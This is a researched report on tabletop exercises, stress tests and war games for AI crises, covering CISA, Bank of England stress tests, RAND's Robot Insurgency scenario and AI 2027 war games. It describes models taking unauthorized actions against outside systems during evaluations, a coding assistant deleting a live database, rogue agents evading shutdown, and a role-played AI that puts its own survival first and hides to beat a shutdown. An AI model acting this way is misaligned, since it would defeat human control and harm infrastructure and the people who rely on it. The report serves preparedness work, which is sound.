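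CISA shows some signs of recovery. Its acting director told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people, and an internal memo covered in *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) listed partnerships among its priorities. But CISA was missing from public discussion of the White House's new AI task force, and experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. Some experts had also doubted CISA's effectiveness before the cuts, so restoring its staff would not necessarily make it effective.

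A company can test its outside contacts with a very small live drill. Someone calls or emails every outside contact in the incident plan, asks whether that person would still handle an AI incident, and records how long a useful reply takes. The drill takes an afternoon and checks whether outside help is available, which tabletop participants usually assume.

### Whose AI is the problem?

Exercise organizers often use "AI" to describe both scenarios in which attackers use AI against an organization and scenarios in which the organization's own AI goes wrong. The difference is easy to miss in an announcement, but it determines what the players practice.

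| Exercise or related work | What the AI does | Whose AI is the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's Reston tabletop, 2024 | Lets phishing through after poisoning; a fake chat model leaks data | The organization's |
| UK financial industry's cyber scenarios | Helps attackers | The attackers' |
| US Army tabletop, 2026 | Speeds up attacks and helps to defend networks | The attackers' |
| G7 financial exercises, agreed in 2026 | Drives cyberattacks on the financial system | The attackers' |
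| Bank of England simulation work | Trades in financial markets, possibly in step with other AI agents | Many firms' at once |

A planner can tell the two scenarios apart by replacing the attacker's AI with a large team of skilled hackers. If the players would make the same decisions, they are rehearsing an ordinary cyberattack, though perhaps an unusually fast one. The speed can still matter, because a bank whose managers need three hours to approve a shutdown may cope with an attacker who needs a day to move through its network, but not with one who needs 20 minutes. But the bank would not learn from this exercise whether it can stop its own AI agent or operate without it.

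In April 2026, the US Army held its second AI tabletop exercise with 14 technology and security companies. Participants discussed a hypothetical crisis in the Indo-Pacific and how AI agents could help fend off continuous cyberattacks, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*. They also considered which defensive tasks the Army could eventually automate completely. Afterward, the Army planned to start testing AI agents with two potential units.

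The players also explored how to lure and manipulate an enemy's AI agents. An enemy could try the same tricks on the Army's agents, and an exercise that included this would rehearse a compromised defender. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, told Axios that the Army was at a "very nascent stage" in working out how to defend the AI it uses. He also argued that AI has to do more than assist human defenders, so an obvious next exercise would rehearse what happens when a defending agent blocks friendly traffic or trusts a planted message.

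In finance, most of the attention has gone to AI-driven attacks. In October 2026, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors agreed to run joint crisis exercises on such attacks. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced the agreement, according to *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026). *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) describes the exercises as tabletops and notes that the scenarios look much like the cyber catastrophes that insurers have modeled for years. This suggests that the exercises will rehearse familiar disasters with a more capable attacker.

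The G7's Cyber Expert Group completed a cross-border exercise in May 2026, according to the Bank of Canada's *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026). Coordination between countries would be just as useful if several international banks had bought the same faulty AI agent from one supplier.

According to *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026), US and European authorities are also examining how banks control their AI agents and whether the banks could recover from serious disruption. These examinations differ from exercises because a bank can satisfy an examiner with a well-written procedure that nobody has tried. For stronger evidence, an examiner could ask to watch the bank suspend a duplicate agent.

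### Stress tests for AI in British finance

On January 20, 2026, Britain's House of Commons Treasury Committee said that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority should run AI-specific stress tests. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the tests were meant to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems. The committee accused the regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach.

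A financial stress test is usually a calculation rather than a rehearsal. Regulators describe a bad situation, such as a deep recession, and banks estimate their losses. An AI version might test what happens to a bank when many firms' trading systems sell at the same time. The Treasury Committee was worried about such "herd behaviour", and about the industry's dependence on a few US technology companies, according to FStech's *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis*.

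A hypothetical market shows how herding works. Ten firms each have an AI agent that sells shares when the price has fallen by a set amount, and each sale lowers the price by another half a percentage point. If all ten agents are set to sell after a 2% fall, a 2% shock triggers every sale and the total fall is 7%. If instead one sells after a 2% fall, the next after 4%, and so on up to 20%, the same shock triggers only one sale and the fall stops at 2.5%.

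In both markets, the danger comes from the similarity between the agents, not from a malfunction or an attacker. A firm can't see this similarity by itself, and if it tested its own agent, it would find that the agent follows a sensible rule. A regulator therefore has reason to run such a test even if every firm already tests its AI carefully.

The Bank of England replied on April 1. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the "wait and see" charge but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis are valuable for understanding AI. She said the Bank is analyzing how AI might affect the economy and core financial markets, and will use the results to inform its wider stress tests. It is also adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests of the industry, and working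 with foreign counterparts on simulations of when AI trading agents might herd and make a crisis worse.

Breeden did not promise a separate AI stress test, and there is a fair argument for that position. The Bank's evidence suggested that financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that threatened the whole system, so a detailed test would have relied heavily on guesses. But the Bank also expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly," and regulators need time to design a test and collect data. If they wait for widespread adoption, a market crash could happen before they have run one.

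Much of what the Bank offered also doesn't serve the committee's aim of building firms' readiness. The Bank's analysis and simulations may improve its own understanding, but they don't make a firm's trading desk any more prepared. The AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests could do more for readiness if some of them involve the firms' own AI. Breeden cites two scenarios that an industry taskforce has already published, but both are about attackers who use AI.

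According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA's reply covers a testing environment where firms can experiment with AI and a review of AI's long-term effects on retail finance. The summary mentions no AI stress test. It also says that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, has asked the Bank and the FCA for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. That work could provide information needed for a stress test, such as how many firms use the same model and what they allow it to do without approval.

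Banks that depend on the same AI supplier face a different problem, because an outage at that company could interrupt many of them at once. The UK can designate important suppliers as "critical third parties," which brings them under financial regulators' oversight. It had designated none when Breeden wrote, although the Treasury expected to make its first decisions in 2026. An exercise on such an outage would need to include the supplier, since a bank's staff can only guess how quickly the supplier will restore its model.

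Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the international Financial Stability Board, raised a similar concern at the end of August. In a letter covered in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026), he told financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for disruption that hits several firms or their shared technology at once. Martin notes that the warning followed incidents in which advanced models took unauthorized actions against outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute.

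Those incidents don't fit either kind of scenario well. The organization whose system the model enters sees what looks like a cyberattack, and its staff would probably look for a human attacker. For the organization running the evaluation, the incident is a failure of its own AI. The people who can stop the model and the people who can see the damage work in different places and may not know about each other. A joint exercise could start with the two groups in separate rooms and measure how long they take to realize they are dealing with the same incident.

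## Government crisis exercises about AI out of control

RAND, a US research organization, runs a series of crisis exercises called "Day After AGI." One problem they rehearse is how officials should respond to a cyberattack before they know whether a hostile state, a terrorist group or an AI system caused it. RAND still treats artificial general intelligence (AGI) as hypothetical. Experts define AGI in different ways, but one common definition is an AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human.

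### The Day After format

A session lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a security crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the meeting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the role-play as light. The player acting as Treasury secretary represents the Treasury's interests but doesn't have to imitate any real secretary.

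In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about a crisis set in the near future. The players work out what the crisis means for national security, discuss options that their fictional staff have drawn up, and recommend a response to the president. In the second turn, the players receive worse or unexpected news and decide again. The facilitator then asks what they think of their first decisions. In some sessions, the players also discuss what the country could have done beforehand.

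RAND calls these sessions both games and exercises, but they are closer to tabletop exercises than to war games because RAND writes the scenario for both turns in advance. The players' first decisions therefore can't change the second turn, but the fixed scenario makes it easier to compare how different groups respond to the same news.

A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND's analysts later search the notes for the judgments that the players' decisions depended on, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the plans (RAND calls them playbooks) they thought someone should write. The notetaker also records needs that the players only implied, so the results depend partly on interpretation. If a player asks whether the power companies will answer the phone, an analyst has to decide whether to treat the question as a missing capability, a missing plan or a passing remark.

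RAND kept the format short so that it could repeat each scenario with many kinds of people. It expects US policy on AGI to develop mainly in response to crises, and hopes officials can at least plan for them. The method is decades old. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers had used it to study nuclear proliferation before they ran it six times in the first half of 1995 on a conflict between Iran and the United States.

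By October 2025, RAND had run 52 sessions of the AGI series using nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player-hours, according to Girven, who works on the series. That works out to about 13 or 14 players per two-hour session. The program has grown since then. RAND's undated web page *"Day After" AGI Games* gives the number of simulations as "hundreds." Sytsma (2026), one of several RAND scenario reports titled *Infinite Potential*, covers 26 sessions on economic and social disruption alone. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could displace workers much faster than existing safety nets could cope.

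### The Robot Insurgency scenario

In Robot Insurgency, the AI itself is out of control. RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. It opens with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible.

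A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and have started to take over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

Fifty people took part, of whom 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Government experience varied a lot between sessions. All 11 players in the fourth session had some, and three had served as principals, the senior rank that the players were portraying. The third session had one current or former official, two senior analysts and nine junior ones, so its discussion is weaker evidence of how a real committee would behave.

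Every group spent part of the first turn debating who was behind the attack and whether China was involved. Smith and colleagues found that the players' preferred response depended heavily on the answer. The last column of the table lists possible consequences of a mistake, which are inferences from the scenario rather than findings.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favored | Possible cost if the suspicion is wrong |
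|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | The United States confronts a country whose help it needs to contain the agents |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it | The coalition spends days hunting for a group that had nothing to do with the attack |
| A rogue AI agent | Cooperate with China immediately to lock down networks | If China did it, China gains time and learns how the United States defends its networks |

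The players considered these responses incompatible. The United States can hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Chinese engineers to help it lock down the world's networks. Doing a little of each might be worse than either, because China would have good reason to doubt an offer of cooperation while the United States was sending warships.

Officials also have to weigh the harm of a mistake before acting against the most likely suspect. Suppose that only China and a rogue AI remain as suspects, and that confronting an innocent China would do 10 units of harm, while cooperating with a guilty one would do 4. If there is a 60% chance that China is guilty, confrontation has an expected harm of 0.4 × 10 = 4 and cooperation has an expected harm of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, so cooperation is better even though China is probably guilty. Confrontation becomes better only when the probability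 that China is guilty is above 10/14, or about 71%.

These numbers are invented, and an official who thinks an unanswered attack would encourage another might reverse them. Two people could therefore agree about the evidence and still recommend opposite responses. Players in every session wanted better forensic work, which would narrow disagreement about the culprit but not about how much harm each choice could cause.

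The players also looked for "no-regret" responses, which make sense whoever is responsible. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. Halden Power's staff had similar options. Isolating a data center could still do a lot of harm, though, if hospitals or banks depend on it.

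Doubt about who attacked also causes problems in exercises without a rogue AI. A report on the website The Republic of Agora (2025) describes mock Principals Committee meetings about cyberattacks by states. The less certain the players were that a government was responsible, the more slowly and tentatively they responded. Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming had the opposite effect in Robot Insurgency, where it led players to lean toward aggressive and preventive action. A rogue AI adds a suspect that the United States can't threaten or negotiate with in any familiar way, and it makes the United States need the cooperation of China, which it might otherwise treat as an enemy.

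### What the players found missing

The players learned in the second turn that AI agents were responsible, but they still had questions about attribution. They wanted to know who had built or owned the agents and whether the attack was accidental or deliberate. They also wanted an assessment of the agents' motives, partly to work out how to communicate with them. "Uncontrolled" could still mean that the AI had failed, had been compromised or was misaligned.

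To answer these questions, the government would need to analyze unfamiliar AI models very quickly. The players weren't sure whether it should build this ability itself or arrange to borrow it from AI companies, where most of the experts work. Even with enough experts, officials could not see much of what the agents were doing unless the owners of the affected networks shared their data.

The players wanted to shut down the riskiest machines without shutting down everything. They had no list of those machines, so they started with the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. Those sectors are very broad. "Energy", for example, covers both a nuclear plant and a local fuel depot. Foreign companies make many of the robots in use, so the government would need their cooperation too. Some players suggested physical switches, because an agent that controls a robot's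 software might ignore an order to stop. The players doubted that the government could carry out a mass shutdown.

They also wanted ways to attack the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They were so short of options that they considered a weapon that could also destroy equipment they were trying to save.

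For recovery, all four groups wanted backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and health care. All four also wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI, and ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis.

Only one of the four groups noted that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks, so officials would need another way to communicate, yet all four recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments. The number of groups that mention a gap is therefore a poor measure of its importance. A single session could easily have failed to reveal this gap, which may be a reason to repeat a scenario.

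Some of the missing plans would require political decisions. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about what civilians should do. Some players thought the threat might justify asking people to destroy dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed and make the crisis worse. In every session, at least some players wanted a plan to keep AI development going during the attack, because they expected to need AI for cyberdefense. Such a plan could conflict with isolating data centers, and someone would have to decide which ones to exempt.

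These lists show what players wanted, but they don't show that any item would have helped. RAND plans to run the scenario again with some of the gaps filled, for instance by letting players attribute the attack quickly or giving them a draft plan to criticize. If players with better attribution still spent the first turn arguing about China, that would be surprising and useful to know. As with exercises in general, it is unclear how much a handful of such sessions can prove.

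### How other crises compare

RAND's other published scenarios mostly concern what people do with AI. In Viral Uplift, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model helped create, causing a pandemic. Several states and other groups then race to get similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 players. The players disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens biological threats or changes them completely, and about whether the government should restrict AI models or concentrate on dangerous groups. Their top priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

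The Two Moonshots scenario is set before any loss of control. China launches a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months, and a US company then says it has already built it and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, over six sessions, players' recommendations followed from their main fear. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up US development or slow down China's, while those more worried about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the US lead to reach an understanding with China. The series also includes a scenario called Cyber Surprise.

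RAND has also used the method in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 players acted as the cabinet of a government that had publicly backed FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. In the second turn, another company let anyone download an equally capable model with few safeguards, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer would no longer solve the problem.

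These officials had to decide whether to act against a company that their own government had promoted and funded. They also had to rely on that company's account of how dangerous its model was, though it had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. The American players in Two Moonshots had a similar problem when a company told them it had AGI. In both cases, officials wanted independent experts who could check the company's claims.

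The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the exercise most comparable to Robot Insurgency. The simulation took place at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington on April 8, 2025, and began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Signs of foreign interference and vulnerable infrastructure followed, and then a hint that China might have discovered AGI. Participants played US bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors including China.

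IST's scenario is probably more realistic about the early stages of a crisis. Robot Insurgency starts with 26 deaths, so the players know they face an emergency, whereas IST's players first have to decide whether anything has happened. However, IST's short account doesn't report what the teams decided, and it offers much less evidence than RAND's. It quotes one attendee, Peter Huang, who said there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and thought it seemed impossible to write a plan that covered every threat.

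Players in these exercises repeatedly had too little trustworthy technical information, and much of what they needed belonged to private companies. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) also recommends more AI expertise in government and more resilient infrastructure. Most of these studies come from RAND and share methods and some authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be.

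RAND has also begun to study how businesses and civil society might help when governments can't act in time. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on interviews and five tabletop exercises. One obvious change to Robot Insurgency would be to include the owners of the robots and data centers as participants, so that they could say whether they would follow a shutdown request.

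### When is control lost?

The European officials discussed at length whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They concluded that governments should agree on thresholds in advance. Setting a threshold for a crisis in which AI escapes control requires a definition of "loss of control," and existing definitions differ on how severe the situation must be.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compare several definitions of loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model." The International AI Safety Report, written by experts from many countries, uses the term only when AI systems are outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control." An earlier RAND report on emergency preparedness falls between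 the two. It describes human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results.

The choice of definition matters for ordinary incidents. The operator of the coding assistant that deleted a live database had failed to direct it reliably, so Stix and colleagues think the EU definition could cover the incident. The International AI Safety Report's definition would not, because the operator easily regained control. A government that used the EU definition to decide when to convene ministers might do so over a deleted database, while one that used the report's definition might wait until ministers could do little.

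Stix and colleagues propose three degrees instead. A "deviation" causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction. They put the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold US agencies used in 2011 to identify cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation. Robot Insurgency would probably count as bounded, although some players thought the situation in its second turn might be nearly impossible to contain.

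The three degrees are more useful for planning than a single definition because each suggests a different level of response, but the evidence behind them is thin. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, only 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They placed each scenario on a graph of severity and persistence, but used the same damage estimate for both. An AI agent that causes $2 billion of damage in an hour and then stops would get the same persistence score as one that causes $2 billion over a year and resists every attempt to stop it. Officials in a crisis would need to know which kind of agent they faced.

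They would also need to classify the event before anyone could add up the damage. A practical threshold might instead use facts available on the first day, such as whether the operator's shutdown command worked or whether copies of the agent are running on computers the operator doesn't own.

### Rehearsing with a rival

All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to cooperate with China against a rogue AI, but they couldn't learn whether China would agree, because every player was a member of the same US committee. IST's exercise included a Chinese role, but a symposium guest in Washington playing that role can only guess how officials in Beijing would react.

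One solution is for rivals to hold exercises together. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) reports this idea from a workshop that OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley organized. Confidence-building measures, such as the crisis hotlines of the Cold War, make states more predictable to each other. Participants thought that tabletop exercises between competitors could help each side understand the other's intentions and emergency procedures. People outside government could hold the first ones, in what diplomats call track 2 talks.

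Large international exercises already exist for cybersecurity. In 2022, more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries took part in Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defense center organizes. Such exercises are easier to arrange among countries that mostly trust each other, and Shoker and colleagues warn that even a simulation can be difficult to arrange where trust is low.

Robot Insurgency suggests specific reasons. To play honestly, each side might have to reveal which infrastructure it can't protect, or how it traced the attack. Each could also use the session to study how the other responds to a cyberattack. The organizers could reduce these risks by inventing two countries and their networks, and by inviting retired officials. The exercise would be less realistic, but the players could still find out whether they understand each other's warnings.

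The idea became more practical in September 2026, when the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A joint exercise could test that channel by again putting two teams in separate rooms. Each team would have some evidence that the other country was attacking its own, although the same AI agents were attacking both. The organizers could measure how long one team took to send a useful message and how long the other took to believe it.

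The European exercises give a reason to do this before a crisis, because the players found international negotiations too slow once the attacks had begun. The players also disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. A US official with evidence of a rogue agent would face the same choice while other officials still suspected China.

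### Does the script assume the threat?

RAND decided that the AI agents in Robot Insurgency would be uncontrollable, so the exercise can't show that such agents are likely. Smith and colleagues say the team deliberately emphasized the risk of losing control because its consequences could be very large, although it is unclear how the risk might appear in reality.

In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) argues that people often treat scenarios of this kind as evidence of the threats they depict. Lawson mainly criticizes AI companies that rehearse a catastrophic cyberattack while trying to persuade Congress to act, but also criticizes RAND's older work. A 1996 RAND study imagined devastating Iranian cyberattacks. Thirty years later, with the United States and Iran at war, Lawson writes that cyberattacks have so far been Iran's least effective response. The old exercises may still have encouraged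 better defenses, but this example shows that a vivid scenario can be a poor forecast.

Critics might also point to the funding, since donors to RAND's work on Robot Insurgency include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have supported a lot of work on the dangers of AI. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings. Readers can't judge from the funding whether the players were right about the missing backups.

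RAND answers the charge that it assumes the threat by saying that it isn't trying to forecast. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness." Lawson partly accepts this argument, agreeing that contingency plans for an uncertain future are important. As with Halden's misalignment scenario, the reply works well for measures that would be useful whether or not the threat is real, such as backups for banks and hospitals.

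It works less well for expensive measures with only one use. For example, a $2 billion system for fighting rogue agents that would prevent $400 billion of damage would be worth buying if the chance of needing it over its lifetime were above 0.5%. Congress can't learn from Robot Insurgency whether that chance is 0.05% or 5%, so it needs other evidence, such as tests of what AI agents can do and records of real incidents.

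The script also influences the findings about the response. RAND withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn and asked players to deal with that uncertainty, so it isn't surprising that they considered attribution important. Their view that the responses were incompatible is more informative, but the script also offered military action against suspected states as an option. To test how much the script matters, RAND could vary the second turn. In some sessions, investigators might find that a state had released the agents on purpose, or that someone had planted the evidence against the AI.

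## War games in which a player acts as the AI

The rogue agents in RAND's Robot Insurgency follow a script, whatever the players decide. For an AI to react when players cut off its access or question its reports, someone or something has to choose its actions during the game. Designers have used dice and written rules, a human player, or a language model for this. Each method involves an assumption about how a misaligned AI behaves.

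In some war games, the players build a powerful AI and someone rolls dice to determine whether it is safe. This is quick and makes it harder for the facilitator to steer the result, but it leaves out tactics that a player acting as the AI could use, such as waiting for the night shift or taking advantage of a manager who approves every request within seconds.

Having a person play the AI assumes that a misaligned AI would act roughly as an intelligent person would with the same goal and powers. That seems reasonable for deceiving an auditor, but more doubtful for a system that can run as thousands of copies or that makes mistakes no person would make.

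Designers may choose a language model to play the rogue AI because many of the AI agents that organizations worry about are built on one. They then have to assume that a model following instructions to play a rogue AI behaves like a model that really has the unwanted goal, and there is little reason to take that for granted.

### Who rules on the outcome?

After a player chooses an action, somebody has to decide whether it works. If the AI tries to copy itself to a rented server while engineers are revoking its credentials, for example, that person decides which side finishes first.

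| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Umpire's judgment | A facilitator or a separate team decides what is plausible | The result depends on what the umpire believes about AI |
| Fixed rules | The game lists the possible moves and their consequences | Players can't try anything the designers left out |
| Matrix game | The umpire weighs reasons why an action would succeed or fail | A persuasive player may beat a correct one |
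| Dice | The umpire or the rules set the odds, and someone rolls | The odds may be guesses |
| Language model | Software combines the players' plans into a story | The model may repeat itself or invent plans |
| Group agreement | The players discuss who would have won | They may all share the same assumptions |

Many games mix these methods. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, note that some games use a separate team of umpires, called a white cell, partly because players may not trust the facilitator to be objective.

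Hogan and Brennen used a language model as the umpire in Snow Globe, the software that also played HAIWIRE. They found that adding the instruction "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to make the model introduce events that no leader had ordered, such as riots. The worst problem was that the model made up decisions for the players. In an exercise about an AI incident, a group could spend ten minutes deciding to leave the agent running, then read that the group had shut it down.

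### Dice: Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race to build very powerful AI. It is a war game because the players' moves change what happens next, though its makers call it a tabletop exercise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. CSER, the Cambridge research center that helped develop the game, lists five versions for different audiences on its page *Intelligence Rising*, including an educational board game.

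Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent, but nobody plays the AI. All four pursue "radically transformative AI," which would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did.

Each turn covers two years. Each team chooses two policy actions, ranging from recruiting researchers to blockading Taiwan, and decides how to spend its research effort. With only two actions, every team has to leave something undone. The teams can negotiate, but they commit to their actions without knowing the others' choices, and they can keep some actions secret. The facilitator then resolves everything at once, using scores for each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

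AI progress follows a technology tree, a chart showing which earlier advances each new one requires. The tree has two lanes, one for language and understanding the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Transformative AI is at the fourth and highest level. New applications bring harms that players can try to reduce, and teams can put research effort into safety.

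When a team deploys transformative AI, a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe. If several teams deploy in the same turn, each rolls separately, and one unsafe AI prevents a good ending. Suppose, for illustration, that each AI has an 80% chance of being safe. The chance of a good ending is then 80% with one team, 64% with two, and about 51% with three, so a race is dangerous even if every team is fairly careful. The separate rolls may exaggerate the effect, because real systems built with similar methods would be more likely to succeed or fail together.

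The players behaved badly in fairly consistent ways. Companies told governments that safety was important and then neglected it themselves. Theft of AI models or research secrets was one of the most common events. In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. In a few games, the teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly. The facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one said no.

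No team about to deploy transformative AI ever delayed because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. The format may explain this better than ignorance does, since at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Teams often reached transformative AI on the final turn, when delaying could keep them from winning and they would not have to play through the consequences of deploying. Some groups paused development before AI reached the highest level, and those games often ended better.

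Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that governments reacted too slowly and that companies outpaced them, but this finding is partly a product of the rules. They designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. Players could have overcome this, so their failure is informative, but it is weak evidence about real governments.

The study reports other limits. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, compared notes for years and wrote the study from their recollections. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players were already interested in AI risk and came from Europe or North America. The facilitators also differed in how they decided whether an advanced AI was safe, so a count of good and bad endings would be hard to interpret.

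In Intelligence Rising, the AI does nothing of its own until the final roll, so players can't catch it in a lie or watch it respond to a restriction. This is the bigger problem for an organization that wants to rehearse an AI emergency. The game is mainly useful for exploring how competition leads people to deploy an AI they don't trust.

### A person: the AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, runs a war game in which a person plays the AI. The game is based on the organization's forecast *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up AI research and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027.

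In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a war game. About a dozen people sat around a conference table. Other participants played the US president and the president's chief of staff, and one represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable each round, including at training its own successors.

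Adler first rolled dice to determine the AI's values. The AI could have ended up sharing human values. Instead, Adler's character was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing what was right for humanity.

This is a much better instruction than "play an evil AI," because an AI with these values can be sincerely helpful for several rounds, until somebody proposes to replace it. Before then, the other players have nothing to detect, except perhaps that the AI is unusually interested in who controls its servers.

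The exercise tests detection only if the result of the roll is kept secret from the other players. Players who know that the AI is misaligned only have to decide how to stop it, without considering whether shutting it down might be a serious mistake. To measure detection, organizers also need to run games with a harmless AI. If a group shuts down four out of five misaligned AIs and four out of five harmless ones, it can't tell them apart.

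The AI Futures Project offers to run the exercise for other groups or let them run it themselves. It does not appear to have published a tally of results across many runs, so most of the public evidence is individual accounts. People are more likely to write about a dramatic game than a dull one, so these accounts are a poor guide to how the games usually end.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an essay by a participant, describes an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*. The AI went rogue so openly that the players agreed to shut down AI around the world. They unplugged the servers but still lost, because the shutdown took a few months and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would probably outmaneuver everyone else.

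The delay is more useful to study than the defeat. The players made a firm decision but carried it out too slowly, and they switched off the other AIs that might have helped them against the rogue one. An organization can check its own shutdown plan for both problems. The defeat is weaker evidence because it depended on the players' opinion of what a superintelligence could do. Nobody had to show how the AI would get from a few hidden computers to victory, and a more skeptical group might have declared the humans the winners after the same events.

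Adler also points out that a person can't think of the plans a superintelligence would. An umpire who lets the player say that the AI "finds a way" has more or less decided the game in the AI's favor, but one who demands a specific plan limits the AI to the player's own ingenuity. A human player is probably more convincing as a company's current AI agent than as a superintelligence, because the company can list the agent's tools and credentials.

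### A language model as a player

In most of the relevant experiments, language models play countries, but the results are still useful evidence on whether a model can stand in for someone else.

Hogan and Brennen had a model play the leaders of two fictional countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, that both wanted the same province. They described each leader as either a dove, who should avoid war at all costs, or a hawk, who should put national aims first. They ran each combination 20 times, and each move covered a year. Armed conflict broke out in one run with two doves, four with a dove and a hawk, and 14 with two hawks.

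The model clearly responded to its instructions, something an earlier study had found models do poorly. But the hawks' instructions explicitly allowed them to start or accept a war, so the result is weak evidence of whether the model understands how a hawkish leader would behave. The difference between one war and four could also easily be due to chance, and Hogan and Brennen caution against relying on the raw probabilities.

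In a 2026 study, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play nuclear-armed opponents. HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* reports that the models played 21 matches, 18 against each other and three against themselves, and that at least one side used a nuclear weapon in 20 of them. The models behaved differently in matches with a deadline than in open-ended ones.

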